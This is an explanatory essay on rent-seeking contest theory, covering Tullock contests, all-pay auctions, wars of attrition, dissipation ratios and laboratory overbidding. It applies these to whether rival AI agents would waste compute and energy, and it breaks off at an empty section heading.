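# Do competing AI agents waste resources the way rent-seeking contestants do?

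## What a rent-seeking contest is, and what the comparison with AI agents assumes

A rent-seeking contest is a competition in which several parties spend resources to capture existing value rather than create new value, and each party's resources are used up whether it wins or loses. The textbook case is several firms lobbying for one monopoly licence. Only one firm gets the licence, but all of them use up lobbyists' hours, travel and legal work, and consumers get no better product. A "rent" here is income above what the same people and equipment could earn elsewhere, usually because some privilege keeps competitors out. Economists say the contestants have dissipated the rent when their combined spending comes close to its value.

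Economists developed the theory of rent-seeking to study monopolies, tariffs and import licences. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, may compete in a similar way, using compute (processing time on computer chips) and electricity instead of hiring lobbyists. Whether the theory's finding about wasted resources applies to them depends on four separate assumptions that are easy to confuse.

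### The cost that economists had left out

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopolies do. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and the value they would have got from the product is lost. Other customers keep buying and pay more, but the monopolist receives exactly what they lose, so economists counted only the first loss as a cost to society. Their estimates of that loss were very small. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reprints some of them. The cost of monopoly in the United States was 0.07 percent of national product in one study and 0.01 percent in another, and none of the reprinted estimates for tariffs in any country exceeded 1 percent.

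Gordon Tullock, an American economist, suspected that the figures left out the cost of obtaining a monopoly. Suppose a firm can drive out its competitors by investing $99, and would then earn a monopoly profit of $100. It will invest, and its accounts will show a profit of $1. An economist who looks only at the accounts will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters, although the firm spent $99 to create it. Tullock published this argument in the *Western Economic Journal* in 1967.

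The 1967 article covered theft as well as tariffs and monopolies, and theft is the clearest example. A stolen $100 moves from the victim to the thief and leaves society's total unchanged, but thieves put time and tools into stealing, and householders put money into locks. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, stress that would-be thieves use up their resources in planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed. Findlay and Wellisz explain that tariffs work the same way, because the industries that want protection and the groups it would hurt both use scarce resources to fight over it.

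The name "rent seeking" came seven years later from the economist Anne Krueger, who did not know Tullock's article. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Krueger studied countries where the government rationed imports by licence, and showed that the kind of waste depended on how officials allocated the licences. Where they allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they did not need. Where they allocated them in proportion to importers' applications, too many small importers set up in business. Where they decided case by case, businessmen travelled to the capital, moved their firms there, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Export subsidies could cause similar waste. According to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, exporters in Turkey shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect the subsidy.

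Krueger put the rents in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income, and those from Turkish import licences in 1968 at about 15 percent of gross national product. These figures measure the size of the prizes. To turn them into a measure of waste, Krueger assumed free entry, meaning that people leave farming to compete for import licences until average earnings in the import trade, counting those who end up with no licence, fall to the farm wage. At that point, the total farm wages they have given up equal the value of the rents. Krueger conceded that the degree of competition for rents is difficult or impossible to observe. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, omits the free-entry assumption and reports both figures as income lost to rent seeking, which Krueger's data do not support.

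### What makes a competition a contest

Later work defined contests in general terms, without reference to trade policy. A contest is a competition in which contestants don't get their effort back, win or lose, and each contestant's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its rivals'. Effort is the money, compute, energy or time a contestant spends trying to win. The prize, V, is the value the winner receives. The dissipation ratio, D, is the contestants' total spending divided by V.

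An example in Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974) shows why D has to include the losers' spending. Ten firms compete for a monopoly worth $1 million, each with an equal chance of winning, and each spends $100,000. The winner comes out $900,000 ahead and seems to have paid very little for the monopoly. Together, though, the ten firms spent $1 million, the monopoly's full value, so D is 1. Posner thought this explained why the cost had gone unnoticed for so long, since most of it comes from failed attempts that nobody connects with the monopoly.

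In an ordinary auction, by contrast, only the winner pays. If the government sold the same monopoly to the highest bidder, the nine losing firms would keep their money.

Market competition also differs in that the effort makes something buyers want. A bakery that loses customers to a better one has also spent money competing and lost, but the town gets better bread. Corchón writes in *The theory of contests* (2007) that a planner who cares about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights, but might subsidise a contest for a research prize. Real cases can fall in between. Posner describes airlines under a regulator's price floor that competed by improving their service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers benefited from the service, but by less than it cost to provide.

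Overusing a shared resource also wastes value, but it isn't a contest. When too many boats fish one lake, the stock declines, but each crew keeps its own catch instead of competing for a single prize. The same is true of programs that slow one another down on a crowded network.

### From effort to odds

Every contest needs a rule that turns contestants' efforts into chances of winning, which economists call the contest success function. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, combines the three standard rules in one framework. Each contestant's performance is its effort plus, in some versions, a random term for luck. A contestant's chance of winning is its performance raised to a power r, divided by the sum of all contestants' performances, each raised to r. The power r is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning.

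With no luck term and a finite r, the result is a Tullock contest, named after Tullock's 1980 model. At r = 1 it works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is a ticket. With no luck term and an infinite r, the result is an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and everyone bears the cost of their own effort. With a luck term and an infinite r, the result is a rank-order tournament, in which the best performance wins but may not come from the contestant who worked hardest. Economists use this tournament to model promotion and bonus schemes, and in it each further unit of effort also costs more than the last.

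In this example, two agents, A and B, compete for a prize of 100. The table shows A's chance of winning when A spends 30 and B spends 20, and when A spends 15 and B spends 5. In the tournament, luck adds or subtracts up to 10 units for each agent, with every value in that range equally likely.

| Rule | A's chance at 30 against 20 | A's chance at 15 against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest, r = 1 | 60% | 75% |
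| Tullock contest, r = 2 | 69% | 90% |
| Rank-order tournament | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| All-pay auction | 100% | 100% |

A leads by 10 units in both columns. A's odds in the tournament stay the same because they depend only on that gap. In the Tullock contest the odds depend on the ratio, and 15 is three times 5. This difference matters when applying the theory to computing because, as Corchón points out, the odds under a ratio rule do not depend on the unit of measurement. They are the same whether one counts chip-hours or chip-minutes.

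Total spending in the first column is 50 under every rule, so D is 0.5. These odds take the efforts as given, but the rule also affects how much each agent would choose to spend. A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts, one for each contestant, where no contestant could do better by changing only its own effort. Efforts of 30 and 20 are not an equilibrium of the Tullock contest with r = 1, because A could cut its effort to 25, saving 5 and losing only about 4.4 in expected winnings.

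### Real costs and transfers

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a lobbying campaign and the legislature votes the measure down. The campaign has used up resources, because the lobbyists and lawyers could have spent those months on other work. If the firm instead hands $100,000 to an official, the payment is only a transfer, since the firm is poorer and the official is richer by the same amount.

Tollison accordingly leaves bribes out of the cost of rent seeking, but makes clear that he is not defending bribery. Posner and Krueger point out that people will compete for an office that brings in bribes. Krueger's examples are the extra years of education they buy and the unemployment they accept while waiting for a post. This is compatible with Tollison's position, because the bribe itself uses up almost nothing, while the expectation of bribes can start a separate contest to receive them, which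 has real costs.

Some rent-seeking spending also benefits someone, so not all of it is waste. When a rent seeker takes a regulator out to dinner, Tollison notes, one should subtract the dinner's value to the regulator from its cost.

The dissipation ratio does not measure any of this, so a high D is not enough to establish waste. If Posner's ten firms had each paid $100,000 in bribes, D would still be 1, but the bribes would have directly used almost no resources.

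### The argument about AI agents

With these terms the argument for expecting waste among rival AI agents has four premises:

1. Rival AI agents are in a contest.
2. Contests of that kind consume much of the prize in equilibrium.
3. Artificial agents spend at least the equilibrium amount.
4. The spending is a real cost in compute and energy.

Rival AI agents would therefore spend much of the value they compete for on compute and energy. Premises 2 and 3 can partly make up for each other. For example, if equilibrium spending is only half the prize, agents that spend twice the equilibrium amount still use up all of it. The argument is harder to repair if premise 1 or premise 4 fails.

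**Premise 1** fits two trading agents that race to exploit the same price gap between two exchanges. The faster one takes the profit, but the slower one still pays for its computing. The premise is false when only the winner pays, as when purchasing agents bid for a server in an ordinary auction. It is also false when the effort improves a product that customers want, when agents merely crowd a shared network, or when effort doesn't affect who wins, for instance because customers choose their supplier out of habit.

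The comparison with rent seeking concerns how much compute a rivalry draws in, so rivalry over computing power is not enough by itself to justify it. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) describe an attacker and a defender who divide resources such as computing power among many websites, where the side that commits more to a site takes it. In the basic model, each side starts with a fixed budget and gains nothing by leaving part of it unspent. An operator can use such a model to decide where to put its compute, but not to estimate how much compute the rivalry would draw in.

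**Premise 2** is false if equilibrium spending is a small share of V. That can happen when there are few contestants, when effort has little influence on the outcome, or when one contestant values the prize far more than the others do. Hillman and Long report that Tullock thought complete dissipation unlikely in politics, because observable rent seeking looked small next to the rents on offer.

**Premise 3** is about behaviour, so the equations cannot show whether it is true. The usual prediction of spending assumes that contestants are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings minus what they spend. People in laboratory contests regularly spend more than predicted, which economists call overbidding. AI agents may or may not overbid. An AI agent is an optimizer, meaning any agent or process that chooses actions by how well they score on an objective. Optimizers include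 trained models and programs that survive a process of selection.

How much an agent spends then depends largely on its objective. An agent whose score leaves out its computing bill has no reason to stop at the equilibrium amount. An agent that maximizes its relative payoff (its own payoff minus its rivals' average) may also spend more, because it gains from a rival's loss as well as from its own profit. The premise is false if training and selection produce agents that end up spending less than the equilibrium amount. Agents might learn to hold back as long as their rivals do, drop out after a run of losses, or reach a spending cap set by their owners.

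**Premise 4** is false if the spending only transfers money and draws in no resources. Posner's calculation assumes that contestants can always buy more of what they need at the same cost. Where supply is hard to expand, some of the extra spending only raises the price, and suppliers keep the difference. For AI agents, that would mean paying the owners of scarce chips more without putting more chips to work. The premise is also weaker to the extent that the computing produces something useful, such as a trained model that can do other jobs. Running chips that would otherwise have stood idle displaces no other work but still uses electricity.

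## How much of the prize equilibrium spending consumes

Premise 2 is about contests in equilibrium. Even when contestants are risk-neutral and maximize their own payoff, as this section assumes, D can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Agents that maximize relative payoff behave differently, and a later section covers them.

### Spending in a Tullock contest

Tullock set out the standard model in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Each of n agents chooses an effort x, measured in money. An agent keeps adding effort as long as another dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. The equilibrium follows in five steps:

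1. Let S be the sum of all efforts raised to r. One agent's expected payoff is V·x^r/S − x.
2. A small increase in x raises that agent's chance of winning at the rate r·x^(r−1)·(S − x^r)/S².
3. The agent stops where V times this rate equals 1.
4. Identical agents choose the same x, so S = n·x^r, and the rate simplifies to r(n − 1)/(n²x).
5. Setting V times this rate equal to 1 gives x = r(n − 1)V/n².

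The n agents together spend n times what each one spends, so the share of the prize they consume is D = r(n − 1)/n. If two agents compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, each spends 25, so together they spend half the prize.

| Agents (n) | D at r = 0.5 | D at r = 1 | Each agent spends (r = 1, V = 100) | Each agent's expected profit (r = 1, V = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
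| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

As more agents join, each one spends less but the total rises. Most of the increase comes early. Going from two agents to five adds 30 to total spending, while going from five to twenty adds only 15. Low decisiveness still limits the total. At r = 0.5, D stays below one half no matter how many agents compete.

The formula holds only while agents expect to at least break even. An agent wins V/n on average, so its expected profit is (V/n)(1 − D), which is negative once r exceeds n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two agents, 1.25 for five and about 1.05 for twenty.

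### Why cheaper compute does not help

In the equations of *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022), cheaper computing does not reduce D, the share of the prize that agents spend competing for it. If each unit of effort costs c, the number of units an agent buys is proportional to 1/c, so total spending and D do not depend on c.

Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, and a chip-hour costs 1. Each buys 25 chip-hours. If the price halves, each buys 50 chip-hours and still spends 25. Since only the ratio of efforts matters, neither agent's chance of winning changes. If each chip-hour still draws the same power, the contest uses twice the electricity.

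A discount for only one side lowers D slightly. If A pays 0.50 per chip-hour while B still pays 1, A buys about 44 chip-hours and B about 22. Each spends about 22, A wins two-thirds of the time, and D falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

### Can spending exceed the prize?

With two agents and r = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total for a prize of 100. Tullock published numerical examples like this one, and the idea that contestants might regularly spend more than the prize is worth stayed in the literature for years.

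Spending 75 each is not an equilibrium. Each agent would win half the time and expect to lose 25, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if one agent spends nothing, its rival can cut its spending to almost nothing, and then the first agent gains by spending again. No pair of fixed efforts is stable, so in equilibrium the agents must choose their efforts at random. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that such an equilibrium exists for every r above 2. If agents can choose any amount, not just whole dollars, D in that equilibrium is exactly 1. For two equal agents, D therefore rises in proportion to r until it reaches 1 at r = 2, and stays there.

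They also gave a short proof that expected total spending in equilibrium can't exceed the prize, V, under any rule of this general type. An agent can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so no agent has a negative expected payoff in equilibrium. The expected payoffs add up to V minus expected total spending, so that difference can't be negative either.

Millner and Pratt predicted that subjects in a laboratory contest with r = 3 would spend 150 percent of the prize, and found that they spent 84 percent. According to Baye and colleagues, the correct equilibrium prediction for this experiment is between 97.5 and 100 percent, so subjects fell short of equilibrium by much less than the original prediction implied.

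The proof depends on two conditions that AI agents might not meet. One is that an agent that stays out loses nothing. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) mentions a model by Appelbaum and Katz in which the losers fund the winner's prize. Agents then spend to avoid losing as well as to win, and their total spending can exceed the prize.

The other condition is that V is what the prize is worth to the agents. If each agent values a win at β times its money value, D measured in money becomes β(n − 1)/n in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Two agents that value a win at three times its money value would together spend 150 on a prize of 100. They would do well by their own objectives while their owners lost money. A developer could accidentally cause this by rewarding an agent heavily for winning.

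### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, no pair of fixed bids can be an equilibrium. If two agents bid 40 and 30, the lower bidder pays 30 and wins nothing, so it would rather bid 0 or 41. Hillman and Samet showed that the agents must randomize their bids, and worked out the probabilities they use.

In an all-pay auction with two agents and a prize of 100, each agent bids a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 60 then beats the rival 60 percent of the time, so it wins 60 on average and costs 60. Every other bid in the range also breaks even on average, and a bid above 100 would lose money, so neither agent can do better than choosing at random. Each bids 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the whole prize. The same two agents would spend half the prize in a Tullock contest with r = 1.

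With more agents, each one bids low more often. When n agents compete for a prize worth V, each bids x or less with probability (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). With five agents, each bids under a tenth of the prize about 56 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when there are two. Each agent's average bid is V/n, so the expected total is V for any n. Some agents may also stay out entirely, but as long as at least two remain, the remaining agents still spend V in total on average.

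Critics of the early estimates had objected to the assumption of free entry, since many political prizes are open only to a few insiders. The all-pay result answered this objection, because two insiders who value the prize equally are enough to make total expected spending equal the value of the prize.

Even when dissipation is complete on average, total spending in a single contest can be above or below the value of the prize. Two agents competing for a prize of 100 might bid 80 and 70 in one contest, for a total of 150, and 15 and 10 in another. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1999) shows that the total exceeds the prize exactly half the time with two agents, and that this frequency falls toward 44 percent as the number of agents grows. A single contest in which rivals spend more than the prize is worth therefore doesn't prove that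 anyone miscalculated. Showing that agents overbid would require their average spending over many contests.

### What brings spending down

Competing agents use up less of the prize when each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as might happen when an agent runs out of its best hardware and has to use less suitable machines. Suppose x units cost x^γ, with γ above 1. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the share of the prize used up in a Tullock contest with r = 1 as D = (n − 1)/(γn). At γ = 2, two agents use up a quarter of the prize, and no number of agents uses up more than half. Each agent stops when the next unit would cost more than it is worth, and all its earlier units cost less than its last one.

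Rising costs don't reduce D in an all-pay auction between agents with the same costs. The agent that exerts the most effort also spends the most, so one can treat each bid as the money spent on it, and D is still 1.

They also don't help in the contests that Frankel and Kartik mainly study, where candidates try to prove their ability. Each candidate knows its own ability, abler candidates spend less for the same effort, and the prize goes to whoever appears ablest. To stand out, a candidate has to spend enough that a slightly weaker one wouldn't copy it. If the organizer makes the test harder, candidates put in less effort but spend more per unit of effort. When the change multiplies everyone's costs by the same factor, these two effects cancel exactly and total spending stays the same.

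The share of the prize these candidates waste depends on how much ability lowers the cost of effort. If abilities are spread evenly and doubling a candidate's ability halves the cost of a given effort, n candidates use up (n − 1)/n of the prize, the same share as in the simple Tullock contest. If doubling ability cuts that cost to a quarter, two candidates use up a third of the prize instead of half. In both cases the share approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

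Suppose A values the prize at 100, B values it at 50, and they compete in an all-pay auction. B will never bid more than 50, so A can guarantee a profit of almost 50 by bidding slightly more than that, and won't accept a lower expected profit. In equilibrium, A bids a random amount between 0 and 50. B stays out half the time and otherwise also bids a random amount between 0 and 50.

We can check this with a bid of 20. If B bids 20, B wins 40 percent of the time, which is worth 20 on average and equals the cost of the bid. If A bids 20, A wins whenever B stays out and 40 percent of the time when B bids. A therefore wins 70 percent of the time overall, for an expected profit of 70 − 20 = 50. A spends 25 on average and B spends 12.5.

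The total of 37.5 is 37.5 percent of what the prize is worth to A, and less than the 50 the agents would spend if both valued the prize at 50. Raising A's valuation reduces total spending because B then stays out half the time. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, the two agents would spend about 33, so the choice of rule makes little difference here, though it doubled spending between agents with equal valuations.

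Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989) uses unequal valuations to explain why so few groups lobby for most political prizes and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. The same reasoning suggests that premise 2 is most plausible for agents that closely resemble one another, such as copies of one model working for similar firms. When one agent can make far better use of the prize than the rest, most of the prize's value remains after the agents' spending. With three or more unequal agents, total spending can also be hard to predict. *The all-pay auction* (1996) shows that when one agent values the prize most and two others tie for second, there are infinitely many equilibria with different total spending.

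Limited budgets can lower total spending. If two agents value the prize at 100 but have only 10 each, both spend all of it, in an all-pay auction or in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and D is 0.2. But a spending limit can also raise the total. *Comparing all pay auctions under complete information* discusses this result, which Che and Gale showed in 1998. Suppose the agents with valuations of 100 and 50 can each spend at most 24, and a coin toss settles ties. B can now match A's highest bid, and an even chance of winning is worth 25 to B, more than the 24 it spends. Both therefore bid the maximum, and together they spend 48, up from 37.5 without the limit.

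Risk-averse agents also spend less. Hillman and Samet proved that in an all-pay auction between equally risk-averse agents, expected total spending is below the prize's value, V, however many agents compete. Whether trained agents are risk-averse depends on their objectives.

### Free entry

A Tullock contest with r = 1 leaves each agent an expected profit of V/n², which attracts newcomers. Suppose that joining costs 4 and the prize is 100. Agents join until the profit no longer covers the cost of joining, which happens at five agents. Each then spends 16 on the contest itself, or 80 in total, and they have spent another 20 on getting in. If joining costs 1, ten agents join, spending 90 on the contest and 10 on entry. The prize is gone in both cases. (When the numbers don't divide so neatly, a little profit remains.)

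When a few agents compete in a Tullock contest, their spending consumes only part of the prize, but free entry can raise total spending to the prize's full value. Entry costs may be low for software agents because they are easy to copy. However, ten copies with one owner do not count as ten contestants if the owner considers their combined spending and winnings.

The number of agents alone does not change average total spending in an all-pay auction, but a minimum bid lowers it. With a prize of 100 and a minimum bid of 20, two agents spend a total of 96 on average, because 4 percent of the time both stay out and the prize goes unclaimed. With very many agents, each is so unlikely to win that about a fifth of the time nobody bids, and average total spending falls to 80. The agents gain nothing from spending less, because the reduction equals the average value of the unclaimed prizes.

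### Wars of attrition

In a war of attrition, the contestant who holds out longest wins. This differs from an all-pay auction because the winner stops spending as soon as the last rival gives up.

Suppose two agents each spend 1 unit per minute competing for a prize worth 100 units. Staying another minute is worth spending another unit only if the rival has at least a 1 percent chance of quitting during that minute. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore has about a 1 percent chance of quitting each minute. On average, one of them quits after 50 minutes, when they have spent a total of 100 units. Hillman and Samet report that the expected total spending equals the prize for any number of equal contestants.

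Single outcomes are more extreme in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction, where no agent ever bids more than the prize is worth. In about one war of attrition in seven, both agents have each spent more than 100 before either quits. Neither has made a mistake, because the money already spent can't be recovered and an agent faces the same choice after 150 minutes as it did in the first. In other equilibria, one agent is certain to fight on, so the other quits immediately and almost nothing is lost. An agent that could convince its rival it would never quit would save both sides the cost.

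### Two results from 2026

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study players who search by making random draws at a fixed cost per draw and can stop at any time. Players can't see each other's draws, and whoever stops on the best draw wins the prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt give the example of firms developing prototypes for a sponsor. They consider AI laboratories tuning model architectures a similar case, though a laboratory's reward also depends on how good the result is. An agent that generates candidate solutions until one seems good enough to submit fits the model well.

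With unlimited draws, the players' total spending equals the prize on average. Suppose four players compete for 100 and a draw costs 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each stops at its first draw from the top 4 percent, which takes 25 draws and costs 25 on average, so together they spend 100. The 4 percent is the number of players times the cost of a draw, divided by the prize, and it doesn't depend on how the quality of draws varies. If draws cost half as much, the players wait for a draw from the top 2 percent, make twice as many draws and spend the same amount.

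The players can't make a profit because drawing again is worth nothing to them. A player who stops on a draw exactly at the cutoff is sure to lose, since every rival will have stopped on something better, so stopping there is worth nothing. Drawing again must then be worth nothing too, because the cutoff is the point where the two choices are equally good. Some of this spending may not be waste, because a longer search also produces a better winning design. Limiting the number of draws lets the players keep some profit. With at most ten draws each, the four players can't spend more than 40.

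*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, two contestants fight a series of battles, both see who won each one, and a rule such as best of three decides who gets the prize. The odds in each battle follow a noisy rule, such as a Tullock contest with r no higher than 1. The paper proves that D, the share of the prize that equilibrium spending consumes, is always below 1 if some finite series of battles can end the contest.

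Their upper limit on D is 1 − φ^L, where L is the smallest number of battles that can settle the contest and φ is the share of a battle's stakes that each of two evenly matched contestants keeps as profit. At r = 1, each wins half the time and spends a quarter of the stakes, so φ is 1/4. For a best-of-three contest, L is 2, so the limit is about 0.94.

Actual spending can be much lower. In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100 with r = 1, the equations give the following:

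| Battle | Chance that it takes place | Combined spending if it does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 32.8 |
| Second | 100% | 18.75 |
| Third | 25% | 50 |

In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, expected total spending is 64, compared with 50 for a single battle. Spending drops in the second battle because the loser of the first must win both remaining battles, so it spends less than 5. The leader can then spend only about 14 and still probably win. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

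Making a contest longer doesn't necessarily raise D, the share of the prize that equilibrium spending consumes, to 1. In a tug-of-war, where the prize goes to the first contestant to lead by a set number of wins, D stays below a fixed level under 1 however large the required lead is. Early wins count permanently, so a contestant who falls far behind practically gives up.

D does approach 1 when leads don't last. One example is a contest that requires many wins in a row, where a single loss wipes out all progress. Another is a tug-of-war that requires a large lead to win and sometimes resets to the start at random. Deng and colleagues compare such contests to markets where new technology keeps reopening the competition, as smartphones did when Nokia was ahead.

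The two results are consistent because they apply to contests with different rules. In the search contest, the best draw always wins and nothing limits the number of draws, so players keep searching until no profit is left. In the multi-battle contest, the weaker effort sometimes wins, which leaves both contestants some profit from every battle, and the rules don't let them add battles until that profit is gone. An all-pay auction shows how much luck matters. It is a single battle with D equal to 1, but the theorem of Deng and colleagues doesn't cover it because luck plays no part in who wins.

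This makes premise 2 most likely to hold for AI agents when they can't observe one another, can keep buying attempts, and only the best result counts. When they compete in the open over many rounds, premise 2 depends on whether an early lead lasts.

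## Why people overbid in laboratory contests

Premise 3 is that artificial agents spend at least the equilibrium amount. Economists have tested the same claim on people since the late 1980s, and most groups of subjects overbid. Whether artificial agents would also overbid depends on why people do. People may overbid because they miscalculate, which a program can also do, or because they enjoy winning, which a program does not necessarily do.

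### A standard experiment

Sheremeta ran a typical experiment in 2010. In each round, four subjects compete for a prize of 120 units of experimental currency. Each starts with an endowment of 120, chooses how much of it to bid, and keeps the rest. One subject wins the prize, and each subject's chance of winning is proportional to their bid, so this is a Tullock contest with r = 1. The subjects play 30 rounds and change groups after each one, which makes it harder for rivals to learn to keep their bids low together.

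The equilibrium bid is 3 × 120/16 = 22.5. Subjects bid 34.1 on average, or 52 percent more. A group of four therefore spent about 136 on a prize worth 120.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 studies of this kind, 28 of which had statistically significant overbidding. Average bids in those 28 were 10 to 256 percent above equilibrium, and the median overbid across all 30 studies was 72 percent. In several studies, the average subject lost money.

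The share of the prize wasted by overbidding depends on the number of contestants. If n contestants overbid by a share b of the equilibrium bid, the dissipation ratio is D = (1 + b)(n − 1)/n. Overbidding by 72 percent gives a D of 0.86 with two contestants and 1.29 with four. Total bids equal the prize when two contestants each bid double the equilibrium amount, or when four each bid a third more than it.

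Lim, Matros and Turocy varied the number of contestants and kept the prize at 1,000:

| Contestants | Equilibrium bid | Average bid | Overbidding | D in equilibrium | D observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% | 0.89 | 2.93 |

Subjects bid about the same amount however many rivals they had, although the equilibrium bid falls by more than half as the number of rivals increases. In the contest with nine contestants, they together spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

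Other studies have a similar pattern. Sheremeta lists 16 treatments (versions of an experiment) with at least four contestants, and in 14 of them the contestants' average combined spending exceeded the prize. That happened in only three of the 18 treatments with two contestants, each time by less than 3 percent.

Bids also vary widely, both between people and from round to round for the same person. In equilibrium all four subjects bid the same amount, but in practice some bid very little and others several times that amount. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, almost 80 percent of participants bid more than the equilibrium amount, so a few reckless bidders did not cause the high average. Price and Sheremeta found that women bid 25 percent more than men, and that subjects who called religion very important in daily life bid 26 percent less than the others.

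### Where overbidding is weak or absent

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in a survey also titled *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that people usually overbid in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but not necessarily in all-pay auctions with two bidders or in rank-order tournaments.

Two bidders in an all-pay auction can waste the whole prize without overbidding, because D is 1 in equilibrium. That equilibrium makes every bid up to the value of the prize equally likely, but subjects mostly bid either very little or a lot.

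Rising costs may restrain people in tournaments by making it expensive to go far above equilibrium. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy tested rising costs in a different contest, where contestants divided the prize in proportion to their bids. Bids in that contest were already closer to equilibrium than in a lottery for the whole prize, and rising costs brought them closer still.

Tight budgets also prevent overbidding. In the two studies in Sheremeta's review that found no significant overbidding, subjects had much less to spend than the prize was worth. In one, the prize was 72, nobody could bid more than 20, and average bids were 30 percent below equilibrium.

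A third exception is contests where losers care who beats them. *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests* (Kovenock, Song and Trevisan, 2026) compared such contests with standard ones that had the same equilibrium. Subjects overbid in the standard contests, but when a loser's payoff depended on the winner's identity, total bids were not statistically different from equilibrium. This does not seem to be a general rule. In *Contests with network-based externalities* (Boosey and Brown), losers with a link to the winner gained or lost money, and subjects still spent considerably more than in equilibrium.

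### Utility of winning

People may bid more because they enjoy winning. To test this, Sheremeta ended the 2010 experiment with a contest for a prize of zero. Subjects knew they would pay for their bids and the winner would receive nothing. More than 40 percent bid anyway, and those who did had tended to bid more in the earlier rounds.

If winning itself is worth w to a contestant, the equilibrium bid is the same as for a prize of V + w. For the pleasure of winning alone to explain the average bid of 34.1, it would have to be worth about 62, or half as much as the prize. That seems high, and the correlation between the two kinds of bid was only 0.31.

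Sheremeta also notes other possible reasons for bidding when the prize is zero. Subjects may have felt that the experimenter expected a bid. Someone who misunderstood the contest for 120 may also have misunderstood the contest for zero, in which case the correlation reflects confusion.

### Mistakes

Economists often model mistakes with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better bids more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. The probability of a bid is proportional to e^(π/μ), where π is the bid's expected payoff and μ measures how error-prone the bidder is. Bidders almost always choose the best bid when μ is close to zero, and choose at random from all the bids they can afford when μ is very large.

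In the four-person contest for a prize of 120, bidding errors cost little. If the other three each bid 22.5, a subject who also bids 22.5 earns 7.5 on average. Doubling the bid to 45 raises the chance of winning from 25 to 40 percent and still earns 3 on average, while bidding nothing earns 0. Overbidding by 22.5 therefore costs 4.5 and underbidding by the same amount costs 7.5, so errors tend to be overbids even before considering the size of the endowment.

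Sheremeta used the endowment, which caps a subject's bid, to isolate mistakes. Some subjects had an endowment of 60 and others 40, again with a prize of 120 and four contestants. Both groups could afford the equilibrium bid of 22.5. Random bids would average 30 with the larger endowment and 20 with the smaller one. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0.

Subjects who bid carefully would have had no reason to change their bids with the endowment. That they did is strong evidence that mistakes matter. It isn't conclusive, because a larger endowment also makes people richer and perhaps more willing to spend. Price and Sheremeta found that subjects bid less when they had earned their endowment than when they were given it.

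Mistakes can also explain why overbidding increases with group size. The equilibrium bid falls as the number of contestants grows, but the average random bid stays the same, so the gap between them widens.

Sheremeta argues that wrong guesses about rivals do not explain overbidding. With r = 1 and a prize of V, someone who expects rivals to spend Y in total earns the most by bidding √(VY) − Y, which is never more than a quarter of the prize. For a prize of 120, the limit is 30, but subjects bid 34.1 on average. People who see their rival's bid before choosing their own also bid too much. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) compared each contestant's effort with the best response to what the rival actually did. Over 20 rounds between fixed pairs, effort was consistently higher than the best response in every treatment.

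### Concern for relative payoff

People may also bid more because they care how their payoff compares with others'. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter first measured how subjects felt about other people's payoffs, using a series of simple choices separate from the contest. Subjects who were spiteful or disliked inequality then put more effort into the contest. However, the contest involved real work instead of bids, so we can't tell from the result how much of the usual overbidding comes from this motive.

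Mago, Savikhin and Sheremeta estimated a model in which contestants could value both winning and doing better than their rivals. They classed 67 percent of subjects as status-seekers and 51 percent as enjoying winning. Showing subjects photographs of their opponents lowered bids, which suggests that people compete less fiercely against someone who isn't anonymous.

Masiliūnas, Mengel and Reiss found that people also overbid less against computers whose actions they know in advance. Spite may matter less against a computer, but knowing its actions also makes the best bid easier to find, so the experiment can't separate these two causes.

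### Distorted probabilities and loss aversion

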